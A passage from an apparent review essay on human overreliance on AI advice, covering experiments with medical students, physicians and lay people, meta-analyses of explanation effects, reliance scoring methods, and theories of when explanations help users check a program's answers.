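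Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, but correct ones did not make them significantly more accurate than students working alone. This is surprising, since students who follow correct explanations should score well. Perhaps many did not follow them, or the groups of about 37 were too small for a modest gain to be detected. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

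Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices, false explanations do more harm than true ones do good. But each student got only one kind of explanation throughout, whereas the net effect of a real program depends on how often it is right. Also, no student saw a wrong answer without reasons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the wrong answer itself.

The other trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, they assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions given to one group, while the other group's suggestions were free of errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

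Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, because both groups received the same kind of text. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the effect of the wrong advice on those who did.

### Why the results differ

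The experimenters used similar language models but made different comparisons.

| Participants | Reasons compared with | Advice right in | Effect of reasons when advice was right | Effect of reasons when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 623 lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Prediction and confidence | 83% of cases | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
| 153 physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Prediction and confidence | 79% | Smaller gain overall, not significant | None detectable |
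| 257 medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | Recommendation alone | 73% | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| 101 radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Shorter answer | 80% with long reasons, 75% with short | Followed more often if the explanation was faulty | Followed about equally often |
| 111 medical students (Teng and colleagues) | No advice | All or none | No significant gain | Significant loss |

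The results for lay people and for Khanna's students agree closely. In both experiments, reasons made people follow the program more, and average accuracy rose because the program was usually right. If reasons add *g* points when the advice is right and subtract *l* points when it is wrong, they raise average accuracy only if the program is right more often than *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is half the time when *g* and *l* are equal. This threshold is 6.5/11.3, or about 58%, for the lay people and 4.9/11.2, or about 44%, for the students. Each program's accuracy was well above its threshold.

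Spitzer and colleagues' result looks like an exception because longer reasons did not lead radiologists to follow wrong advice more often. However, the short standard answer already contained some reasons, so any persuasive effect of having reasons at all was present in both groups. The radiologists were also judging scans within their own specialty, and they rejected most of the wrong diagnoses even when they saw only the short answer. Their expertise protected them less from the lists, which suggests that its protection depends on how the advice is displayed.

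Xu and colleagues found that the weakest participants deferred most, while Khanna and colleagues found that competent but uncertain students were hurt most by rationales for wrong advice. These findings are compatible because wrong advice mainly hurts students who would otherwise have chosen the right drug. In an experiment on a very hard task, such as diagnosing rashes from photographs alone, few participants would have been right without help, so wrong advice looks harmless.

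### Advice before or after a first answer

Half of the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments answered before seeing any advice and again after seeing it. The other half answered with the advice visible, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57).

The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first. Among lay people it rose by 8.4 points on average, but the rise was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians the largest rise was 19 points, with written rationales. According to the preprint's abstract, showing advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the program was wrong, but the comparison of final accuracy doesn't support so strong a claim. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to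 a diagnosis before seeing the program's. Their own experiment provides suggestive evidence for this at best, because of how they defined deference and how few cases each physician saw in which the program was wrong.

Khanna's students all committed to an answer before seeing any advice and were paid for accuracy, yet those who had started with the right drug still moved most of their points away from it after wrong advice. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Both findings could hold if early advice influences people more, whether it is right or wrong.

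### Written rationales and other kinds of explanation

In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, lay people followed the program most with written rationales, less with similar photographs and least with saliency maps, whether its advice was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that people have to interpret a map and compare similar photographs, while a written rationale connects the picture to a conclusion for them. They recommend similar photographs for the public because these require people to look for themselves. Yet people shown similar photographs lost 17.0 points on wrong advice, more than the 14.6 points lost by those who saw only the prediction.

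Written rationales also increased reliance on wrong advice in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. They did not have this effect on physicians diagnosing rashes, but those physicians' accuracy was already low and could not have fallen much.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for a conversational program to present its reasoning: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with key phrases highlighted. Twenty-two general practitioners used the program to diagnose lung conditions. They trusted the highlighted text most and preferred it, found the decision tree the least demanding to use, and took longest with the flowchart. Accuracy did not depend on the format.

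The practitioners chose from three possible diagnoses and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the program and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They made so few mistakes that no format could have shown much advantage.

Specialists have benefited from explanations closer to their own way of working. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with a program's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations came with them. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles. The average gain was significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

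## Pooled results and the scoring of reliance

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a small effect of explanations. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate the effect more precisely. Because the tasks differ, researchers first convert each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means that one group's average was 5 points higher.

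### Reasons compared with no advice and with advice alone

An experimenter can compare advice that comes with reasons to no advice, or to the same advice without reasons. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the reasons. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made both comparisons by testing people with no advice, with a program's predictions, and with predictions plus reasons. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) list its results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People judging whether someone's income exceeded a threshold were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with predictions and 73% with predictions and reasons, so 6 of the 9 points gained came from the advice itself. On a second task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the corresponding figures were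 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0%.

Two meta-analyses report both comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues used nine articles. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) used 27 articles reporting 33 studies. Both included only tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
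|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 5,083 |
| | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 999 |
| | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

Explained advice clearly leads to better decisions than no advice, but the explanations add very little to the advice alone. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, Haag's effect size of 0.09 amounts to about one more correct decision in 110.

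Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect of adding reasons was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer significant.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature weights and similar methods had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between the types were not significant. Because he searched for these three types, we can't infer much from his result about the written rationales that language models now produce.

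An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another similar experiment would probably fall. For advice with reasons compared with advice alone, the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so adding reasons could plausibly cause anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. In Haag's larger collection, removing five unusual results left an effect of 0.10 and little variation beyond chance, which suggests that most explanations change accuracy only slightly.

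### People with a program against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested for complementary performance, where people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (pooled effect 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

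When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, programs for two tasks were each right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the program, so they would have done better by always following it. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program.

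The AI's explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on them. But their analysis compares conditions with and without explanations across all the experiments, so differences in task or program could mask an effect. Haag tested this more directly, using only studies with their own control groups, but also found little benefit.

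In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and objected that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on correctness.

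| Conditions with explanations | Effects | Against the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the right answer | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the right answer | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the program is. This is plausible, since someone who learns that a highlighted word accompanied a mistake can be more careful next time. But none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, and those that gave it may differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback and also chose cases on which people and the program were about equally good. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of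 the effect stayed the same. The positive estimate still rests on only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero.

The −0.31 compares people who received advice with explanations against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It doesn't show that explanations did harm, because people who saw the same advice without explanations might have done just as badly.

### Reviews of studies in health care

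Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They did not pool the results, because the studies measured different things. The findings were positive in 121 studies by each study's own standard, which might be accuracy, speed or whether clinicians liked the program. Many of these studies compared clinicians with and without AI, which tests whether advice helps but not whether explaining the advice adds anything.

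Fifty-three of the studies examined explanations or displays of the program's uncertainty. In 38 of them, these made the program easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the program too much. The two counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both. Counting studies gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effects, so the larger count does not mean that the benefits outweigh the harms.

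Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together seldom outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a mostly non-medical literature.

### Why the results are hard to pool

The accuracy of the advice is the biggest obstacle to pooling results, because an explanation that only makes people defer more helps when the program is good and hurts when it is poor. A meta-analysis that averages experiments of both kinds may report no effect, even though people responded to the explanation in the same way. Haag wanted to account for the accuracy of the predictions but could not, because most studies did not report it or it varied too little between them.

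Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues treated a confidence figure as one, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence figure as advice alone. In the large experiment by Bansal and colleagues, everyone with advice saw a confidence figure, so Schemmer and colleagues included it in their comparison with no advice but not in their comparison with advice alone. The experiment supplied 14 of the 33 results in the comparison with no advice, and another article supplied nine. Results from the same experiment tend to resemble each other, so the interval around 0.59 is probably too narrow.

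The standardised scale also makes the size of an effect depend on the number of cases in the test. If everyone in an experiment has a 70% chance of getting each case right, chance alone will give scores a standard deviation of about 14.5 points on a 10-case test and about 6.5 on a 50-case test. An explanation that raises accuracy by 5 points then has a standardised effect of 0.35 on the short test and 0.77 on the long one. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15, and that their own weighting did not take this into account.

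The largest effect of adding explanations to advice in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, 1.36, came from an experiment on insulin doses. The 15 people who saw examples explaining the advice scored 73% on average, compared with 65% for people who saw only the advice. But Schemmer and colleagues also report that the original experiment found no significant difference. They had to calculate some standard deviations from other published figures, and an error in those calculations may explain the discrepancy.

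Meta-analyses leave out many experiments. Haag found 235 reports on the right topic and rejected 82 because they had no suitable control group. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to agree on benchmark tasks and payment schemes, and to always report how the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

Even with shared tasks, accuracy would be the wrong measure for some advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answer can be partly right or can concern a matter of opinion. If a physician accepts a treatment plan with four sound steps and one dangerous one, scoring the whole plan as right or wrong would not single out the dangerous step.

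### Scoring reliance from the first answer

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had people decide, see the AI's advice and decide again, to separate reliance from mere agreement. They excluded cases in which the first answer matched the advice and calculated two rates from the rest.

Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person changed to the program's right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right)

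Relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice) ÷ (all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong)

Someone who relies perfectly scores 1 on both measures. Always switching gives scores of 1 and 0, and never switching gives 0 and 1.

Suppose two groups of people judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. One group sees only a program's advice, and the other also sees the reasons for it. In both groups, each person's initial answer and the program's advice are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the program is right in 20 cases, and only the person is right in the remaining 10. Nobody changes an answer that the program agrees with.

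| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (20 cases) | 7 | 14 |
| Kept right answer against wrong advice (10 cases) | 7 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 7/20 = 0.35 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Right decisions (100 cases) | 60 + 7 + 7 = 74 | 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 |

Giving reasons raised the score by 4 points, but the two rates show that people also gave up more of their own right answers. When cases where people already agreed with the advice are included, the group with advice alone followed 13 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 65%. In 10 of those 13 cases, people had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

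The rates also make published results easier to compare. For example, the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues had a relative AI reliance of 0.10 and a relative self-reliance of 0.86.

But the method requires people to record a first answer, which can itself affect how they respond to the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this step-by-step format, and that 20 had novices as participants. The interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

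### Comparison with an ideal user

A perfect score on both rates may be impossible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to scoring reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a user may have good reason to follow advice that is 80% likely to be right even when it turns out wrong. Their framework compares real users with an ideal one who sees the same case, the same advice and her own first answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one.

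Suppose users in the invented data can see whether a case is typical or unusual. Of the 30 disagreements, 20 concern typical cases, and the program is right in 16 of these. The other 10 concern unusual cases, and the program is right in only 4. The ideal user follows the program on the typical cases and her own judgement on the unusual ones, and makes 60 + 16 + 6 = 82 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the program (80) and never following it (70), so the combination can add at most 2 points.

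The ideal user accepts wrong advice in 4 of the 10 cases where her first answer was right, because nothing on the screen could have shown her that it was wrong. Her relative self-reliance is only 0.60, and her relative AI reliance is 0.80.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user follows the program. For the ideal user it is 20 of 30. They split a real user's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the program too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score an ideal user could get if she had to follow the program exactly as often as the real user did.

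| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the program in disagreements | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Best possible score at that reliance level | 76 | 82 |
| Actual score | 74 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 82 − 76 = 6 points | 82 − 82 = 0 points |
| Discrimination loss | 76 − 74 = 2 points | 82 − 78 = 4 points |

The group given reasons followed the program as often as the ideal user, but in the wrong cases. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this group does not overrely, even though it accepted wrong advice in 6 of the 10 cases where people had been right at first. A designer who saw only the reliance level would think the explanation had solved the problem.

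To make experiments comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that the combination could add, which is 2 points here. The group given advice alone then has a reliance loss of 3 and a discrimination loss of 1. When the possible gain is this small, an experiment has little chance of finding complementary performance, whatever explanation participants are given.

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations cannot help the benchmark's ideal user, because a program computes them from the case and the advice, which she already has. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real users make better use of that information. However, they assume that the ideal user already knows how reliable the program is on each kind of case. A clinician new to a program does not, and a saliency map that highlights bones instead of lungs could give her evidence about its reliability that neither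 the X-ray nor the diagnosis would.

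## When an explanation helps a user detect errors

Adding explanations to a program's advice hardly changes users' accuracy on average, but that average combines experiments in which explanations made the program's mistakes easier to notice with others in which they made them harder to notice. A good theory would predict which effect will occur. Two related proposals start from the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

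### Checking an answer instead of finding it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the advice. Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions about single cases, and accept that explanations can also help developers find faults in a model or regulators inspect it.

Their main example is a maze. A program reports that there is a way through, and without an explanation the user can only believe it or solve the maze herself. If the program draws its path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. The check may only be able to confirm a correct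 answer, since a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way through.

Highlighting part of a text can be enough for a user to check a program's answer to one question but not to another. If a program answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names his birthplace, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may praise the effects and still call the film terrible.

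On this view, whether an explanation describes the program's computation faithfully hardly matters for a single decision. An inaccurate explanation can help if it lets the user confirm the answer, and an exact one, such as a long list of a model's coefficients, can be useless. Marusich and colleagues describe a consistent result from an experiment by Martens and others, in which rewriting feature weights as a story greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not change whether they agreed with its predictions.

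An explanation that users can check can make even an inaccurate program useful. Fok and Weld imagine a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. If users can always tell when it is right, they can accept those answers and sort the other pictures themselves. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would score 55%. Explanations that only made people trust this program more would greatly reduce their accuracy.

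For evidence, Fok and Weld classified the explanations in 29 published tests of people working with a program.

| Did the explanation let users verify the advice? | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No complementary performance |
| No | 3 | Complementary performance, but also without the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | Complementary performance |

The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for the law school questions of Bansal and colleagues. If an explanation is classified as checkable partly because it worked, the results cannot disprove the theory. A fairer test would vary how easy the explanation is to check and keep everything else the same.

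### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They treat overreliance as a choice, not an unavoidable bias. A user can solve the problem alone, check the program's answer or accept it without checking, and she weighs the effort of each option against what she expects to gain.

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the program is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 40 cents per case on average. Catching and correcting every mistake would earn 50, so checking is worthwhile only if the user would do it for less than 10 cents per case. If the program were right 98% of the time, checking could add only 1 cent. By this reasoning, people will check less as programs improve, unless the remaining mistakes are serious.

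In the experiments, paid online participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated program suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes. People in pilot tests scored 83.5% without help. Some participants also saw the program's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

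The first experiment had 340 participants. Those who saw only the suggested exit overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the path to the exit reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, where following a line saves a long search, but had no measurable effect on it in the others. In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw the path were also more accurate in the hard mazes.

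In one later experiment, one group read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it drawn. In another, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only, minus drawn path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
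| | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Path in words, minus drawn path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus, minus 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Positive numbers mean more overreliance in the first condition. They are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points.

The written path contained much the same information as the drawn one but was tedious to follow, and people who received it accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those with no explanation. This is some of the best evidence that ease of checking matters. One weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two displays. They recruited the group with written directions later and compared it with participants from the first experiment.

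In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but designers can hardly copy this method, because a program that could mark where its own reasoning went wrong would not need to give the wrong answer.

The researchers also measured how much people valued explanations. They offered 76 participants a choice between solving a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits, then adjusted the lower sum until the two offers seemed equally good. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for a drawn path than for written directions.

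Vasconcelos and colleagues offer their account as an after-the-fact explanation of earlier disappointing results. They suggest that reading an argument for an answer to a law question takes about as much effort as answering it, and that a short review is easy to judge without highlighted words. Their mazes had definite answers that anyone could recognise, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A real program's explanation may contain no visible mistake when its advice is wrong.

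### How much should a convincing reason change a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the belief a user should hold after reading an explanation. Suppose a program is right 73% of the time, as in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues with medical students, and it gives a convincing reason. Let *a* be the probability that it gives such a reason when it is right, and *b* the probability that it does so when it is wrong. The probability that the advice is right, given the reason, is

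0.73*a* ÷ (0.73*a* + 0.27*b*).

If convincing reasons are equally common for right and wrong advice, *a* equals *b*, the two cancel out, and the probability that the advice is right stays at 73%. Even a fluent reason full of correct medical facts should then not make the reader more confident. A reader who believes that convincing reasons are twice as common for right advice will calculate 1.46 ÷ (1.46 + 0.27), or 84%. If they are in fact equally common, she is overconfident by 11 points every time she reads a convincing reason.

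Suppose the reader now examines the reasons and finds a flaw in 60% of explanations for wrong advice and in 10% of explanations for right advice. In 1,000 cases, she would see the following.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Probability that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw found | 657 | 108 | 657 ÷ 765 = 86% |
| Flaw found | 73 | 162 | 73 ÷ 235 = 31% |

When she finds no flaw, she is about as confident as the reader who was merely impressed (86% against 84%), so a questionnaire might not distinguish them. But her confidence is justified, and it falls to 31% in the 235 cases where she does find a flaw. Her confidence still averages 73% over all 1,000 cases. Explanations can justifiably raise a reader's confidence in some cases only if they lower it in others, so an explanation facility that always makes users more confident is misleading them some of the time.

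Finding a flaw improves the decision only if the user can replace the advice with a better answer. In yes-or-no cases, she can accept advice that seems sound and reverse the rest, which gives 657 + 162 = 819 right decisions instead of 730. Khanna's students had to choose among five drugs, so rejecting one did not tell them which was right. A student who rejected every flawed recommendation would give up 73 right answers, so she would have to find the right drug in at least 45% of the 162 wrong cases to break even. Fok and Weld note that a program can be wrong for a plausible reason, which leaves the user no flaw to find, or right for a bad reason, which leads her to reject a correct answer or solve the whole problem again.

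Khanna and colleagues built a model of this kind. It multiplies the weight of the recommended drug by *e*^(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. The reader above who treats convincing reasons as twice as common for right advice is using a factor of 2, or λ*q* = 0.69. The students' average behaviour corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.4 when the recommendation was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. If the difference is real, the students got a little useful information from the reasons, but it could be due to chance.

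The model assumes that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers. This is a strong assumption, because a careful reader might find more flaws in the reasons for wrong ones. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment, every step-by-step explanation of a wrong diagnosis was faulty, yet radiologists followed about 30% of these diagnoses.

Khanna and colleagues also found that adding reasons to the advice made students shift their points further, by an extra 0.084 after wrong advice and 0.030 after right advice, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. They concluded that explanations make it harder to tell good advice from bad. However, right advice more often agreed with a student's first answer, so students had less cause to shift their points after it.

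### The feeling of having understood

The calculation assumes that the reader knows how good she is at finding flaws. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that she may not. Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing a step-by-step account of how four of these things work, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

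Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults recognise the illusion that they understand something once they try to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that before then, people asked how a device works may be thinking about how to operate it, which is an easier question.

In these experiments people produced the explanations themselves, whereas users of a consultation program read explanations produced for them. Some evidence suggests that reading has a similar effect. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. For AI, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and others in which people felt they understood a program after reading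 its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

A reader under this illusion overestimates how often she would notice a flaw. Suppose she finds flaws in 10% of explanations for right advice and 15% of explanations for wrong advice, but thinks she would find them in 60% of explanations for wrong advice. When she finds nothing wrong, she concludes by Bayes' rule that the advice has an 86% chance of being right. The true figure is 74%, so she has learned almost nothing from reading the explanation. Khanna's students may have made this mistake. Their certainty, measured by how far they concentrated their points on a few drugs, rose from 0.84 to 0.89 out of 1 when they were given reasons, even for wrong recommendations.

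The research on zippers suggests asking the user to explain the advice in her own words before she accepts it. A student who had to write down why a drug suits this patient might notice a step that she could not justify. Checking would also take more effort, so by the cost-benefit account she would need a good reason to do it properly.

### Knowledge, time and the task

Fok and Weld compare a program with one member of a group who has the right answer and must convince the others. In 1980, the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos listed four conditions for convincing them. The group must share a language or a system of mathematics, and have enough information to settle the question. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. When a puzzle meets these conditions, one person with the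 right answer is enough for the whole group to solve it.

A user's knowledge determines which steps of an explanation she can check. A lay person who read that the two halves of a mole did not match, as in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, could confirm this by looking but, unlike a dermatologist, could not check whether the mismatch pointed to cancer.

Knowing where a system is likely to fail can help a user detect its errors even without an explanation. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. A physician who knows that a program was developed on adults can likewise be careful when the patient is a child.

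An explanation can't help a user detect errors if checking it takes longer than the user has. A physician may have time to check a reference to a clinical trial when writing a guideline but not in an emergency. MYCIN's users could have traced a conclusion back through its rules one command at a time, which is more like following a maze path described in words than one drawn on the maze.

In some tasks, the user doesn't have enough information to settle the question. Two loan applicants can have identical records, and one may repay while the other defaults. If a program approves both, no explanation based on their records can show the bank which approval is the mistake. The same applies to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a patient will benefit from a treatment that helps only some people for unknown reasons.

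The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues also lacked some of this information, because the documents behind each verdict did not name their sources. Participants could check whether a document supported the verdict but not whether it was reliable. They still rated the documents the most useful thing on the screen. Participants who trusted the program more tended to use its written reasons, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. So the people most inclined to accept a wrong verdict may have been the least likely to look at the evidence against it.

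### Results that do not fit

Some results, including one from the maze experiments, are hard to reconcile with these theories. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that drawing the path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but they found no measurable reduction. Yet people gave up more money for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, so they evidently thought it saved them effort. The researchers suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough. Without a way to determine in advance how hard a maze must be, the cost-benefit account can explain either result.

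The Michigan heat maps should have been easy to check, since any clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, not the bones. Fok and Weld say an explanation should raise concern in a similar case, where a program diagnoses lung cancer by highlighting something outside the lung. Yet the Michigan maps did not measurably help. The clinicians may have misunderstood the colours, in which case they lacked knowledge about explanations, not disease. They may also have noticed the problem but been unable to ignore the program's rating, a possibility neither theory covers.

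The theories also do little to account for why an explanation would make people worse at noticing errors, as the model's numbers did in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. If the numbers were too much work to check, people could have ignored them and done as well as they would have without them. An explanation can distract even someone who never tries to check it.

Genc and colleagues found that highlighted words helped lay people reject wrong readings of radiology reports. This is a problem for the theory, because Fok and Weld classify highlighted words as uncheckable in most of the experiments they list. They accept that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, as words like "left" did in this study, but expect this to be rare.

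The results on law school questions are the hardest to explain. Cohen and colleagues' participants did much better with reasons from a language model than with reasons from an expert, although both were written arguments that they could compare with the question. One kind may have been easier to check, but nobody measured this, and the groups were small.

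## What an explanation is for when the user cannot check it

The maze experiments tested people who could check an explanation if they made the effort. Many readers of explanations cannot. A patient cannot judge the reasons for choosing one chemotherapy drug over another, and a general practitioner may not know whether the patch that a saliency map highlights on a brain scan is suspicious. The usual case for showing them reasons assumes that they can. It has four premises:

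1. The explanation reflects how the program reached its advice.
2. The user can judge whether the reasoning is sound.
3. The user does judge it.
4. The user's judgement separates right advice from wrong advice.

If all four conditions hold, the explanation will help the user follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but any of them can fail. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, GPT-4V wrote the reasons for another network's predictions, so the reasons did not reflect how that network had reached its predictions. Lay readers could not judge whether a lesion's uneven halves pointed to cancer. Dijkstra's participants who accepted every mistake seem not to have tried to judge the advice. And a bank that carefully examines the reasons for approving two identical loan applications still can't tell which applicant will default.

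A user who can confirm the answer herself, as she can with a path drawn through a maze, does not need the first premise, but a user who cannot judge the reasons does.

### What a lay reader can still judge

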